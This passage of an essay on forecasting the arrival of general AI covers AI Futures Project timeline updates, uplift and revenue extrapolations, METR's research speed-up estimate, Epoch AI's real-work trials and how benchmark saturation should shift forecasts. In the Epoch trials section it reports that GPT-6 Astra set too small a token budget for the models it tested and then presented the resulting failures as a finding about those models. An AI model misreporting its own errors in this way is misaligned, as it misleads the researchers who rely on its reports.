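AI 2027 also used a simpler method, which extrapolated METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028, whatever its length today. Lifland replied that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also think accelerating growth less likely at that point, and he changed the model so that the probability of acceleration rises with the horizon.

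In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for superintelligence later, to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers. As results came in up to July, the group also raised its estimate of how fast the world was following the scenario, from 65% of the predicted pace to about 75%.

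In August the group stopped relying on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody could say which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

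months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo guessed an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. These guesses imply log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months. Other figures mentioned would give quite different dates if the requirement stays at 20.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Date of the automated coder |
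|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey, April) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's estimate) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 (bottom of METR's estimate) | 5 months | spring 2030 |

METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Any bias among Anthropic's staff would make their figures too high. Uplift is measured at work, so it avoids the question of whether a test skill carries over, but nobody has yet measured it well.

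The third method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, so a forecaster can extend that relation to a level of revenue that would suggest automated coding. Kokotajlo was struck that he got about the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, so their agreement mostly shows that his guesses were consistent.

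The larger change came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted these estimates as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The speed-up came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario.

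They now use several methods to forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers.

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
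| Uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

All the authors concluded that this system will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That second milestone meets most definitions of general AI, so the forecast no longer depends on a benchmark being saturated.

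The rows of the table are less independent than they look, because most draw on what Anthropic or METR has reported about one company. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase on a logarithmic scale, the same share that turns a doubling into the estimate of 1.7, the speed-up from AI is between 1.2 and 2.4. The earliest date comes from keeping only the model runs that match a surprising result. That makes sense if the model is sound and its inputs were off, but the surprise is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed and reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that there might be errors.

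Still, a measured speed-up in research is better evidence about the date of general AI than a benchmark score, because it bears directly on how fast AI will close the remaining gaps, whatever they are.

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has tested whether benchmark skill carries over to real work by giving models its own employees' tasks. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job with AI, which failed every task. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho gave AI a 5% chance of being able to write a publishable article from supplied data by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around the start of 2029. Even for moving a finished article from Google Docs to the website, he put the 50% date at mid-2028, because the AI had trouble with the footnotes.

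By October the trial had grown to 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two models met 65% of the requirements for a human employee's work. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

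In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still didn't meet the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ a great deal at real work. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

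Eleven tasks at one research institute are a small sample, but other tests of finished work show similar results. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in June that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3% of a set of long office tasks with thousands of messy input files. The need to meet every criterion helps to explain such low figures. If a report has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 90% of the time, the whole report is acceptable only 35% of the time. At 99% per requirement, it is acceptable 90% of the time. Usefulness can therefore lag far behind average scores for years and then catch up quickly.

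There are signs of that happening. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time. It now partly automates that step in its daily work. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). If the log odds keep rising at the same rate, AI would complete half the projects by about March 2027 and 90% by the end of that year. But two points so close to zero are a poor basis for a projection, as the forecasts of MATH showed.

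Even a score of 90% would not be conclusive. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but they don't think high scores would imply that AI can do a whole digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. The NLP researcher made much the same objection in 2020 about far easier tests.

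In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the length of the tasks that AI completes at 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google with the length that *AI 2027* predicted for the same date. He finds that the prediction was more than 100 times too high. He acknowledges that *AI 2027* had warned of a gap between benchmark times and real ones. He accepts that exponential growth would close a hundredfold gap in seven doublings, so his case against short timelines depends on growth being slow.

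The forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. The rough 80% horizons for OpenAI's internal work imply a doubling time of 23 months. At that rate, AI would reach month-long tasks in about 18 years, compared with a little over three years at METR's doubling time of 131 days. However, Naam's evidence for slow growth is weak, because the 50% horizon on the same work has grown much faster.

Others drew the opposite lesson from the same year. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" general AI. When told to launch a business, the model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick's definition of general AI covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, and he notes that most jobs involve more than that.

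Epoch AI's results and the AI Futures Project's conclusion can be reconciled. Suppose an AI's drafts always fail the employee standard, but correcting one takes half as long as doing the work from scratch. The AI then doubles the employee's speed without automating any task. A large speed-up in AI research is therefore compatible with failure on all 11 of Epoch AI's tasks. The failures show that the gap was still open in November, but the speed-up suggests that it will close sooner than the old pace implied.

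How much sooner depends on whether AI caused the acceleration at Anthropic. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. He also complains that outsiders can't check because Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. But METR had inside access and still judged that AI was probably the main cause, and its judgment deserves more weight than an analysis of public data. On balance, the evidence from 2026 justifies shorter timelines than people held at the start of the year, but it is not strong enough to make 2027 much more likely than the few years after it.

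### When saturation should change a timeline

How far a saturated benchmark should move a timeline for general AI depends on why it was saturated. Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark to be saturated in 18 months and general AI to follow 42 months later, five years after the forecast, but the benchmark is saturated in 12 months.

- If AI progress in general is running 1.5 times as fast as expected and continues to do so, the gap will take 28 months. The total falls to 40 months, and the timeline shortens by 20.
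- If the forecaster misjudged only how hard the test was, and a model that saturates it has as much left to learn as before, the timeline shortens by six months.
- If developers trained for the test and AI is otherwise where the forecaster expected, the gap is six months longer than planned and the timeline stays the same.

Results on other tests can help distinguish general progress from training for one test. Only general progress should raise scores on unrelated benchmarks and improve performance on real work at the same time.

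Forecasters should usually not change their timelines when a benchmark saturates on schedule, because they have already allowed for it. How much a result should change a timeline also depends on how hard the test is. Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI is equally likely to be three or ten years away, for an average of 6.5 years. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the effect.

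| Test | Chance of saturation this year if general AI is 3 years away | Chance if it is 10 years away | Average wait after saturation | Average wait if not saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 70% | 6.1 years | 8.3 years |
| Hard | 40% | 5% | 3.8 years | 7.3 years |

Saturating the easy test shortens the expected wait for general AI by only about five months, because models were already likely to saturate it, while failing to do so is much more informative. For the hard test, success is much more informative than failure.

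A forecaster should lengthen a timeline when models take longer than expected to saturate a benchmark, unless faulty items are keeping scores down. The forecaster should also lengthen it when models saturate a test that had seemed a good stand-in for some kind of work, but the work doesn't change. The lag between score and usefulness is then longer than assumed, and the forecaster should allow for a longer lag after similar tests.

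WinoGrande is now an easy test. A new few-shot score of 94% should not change anyone's forecast date for general AI, because some model has probably scored that high already. A score of 80% from one of the best current models would be more surprising, though the test set-up would be the first thing to check.
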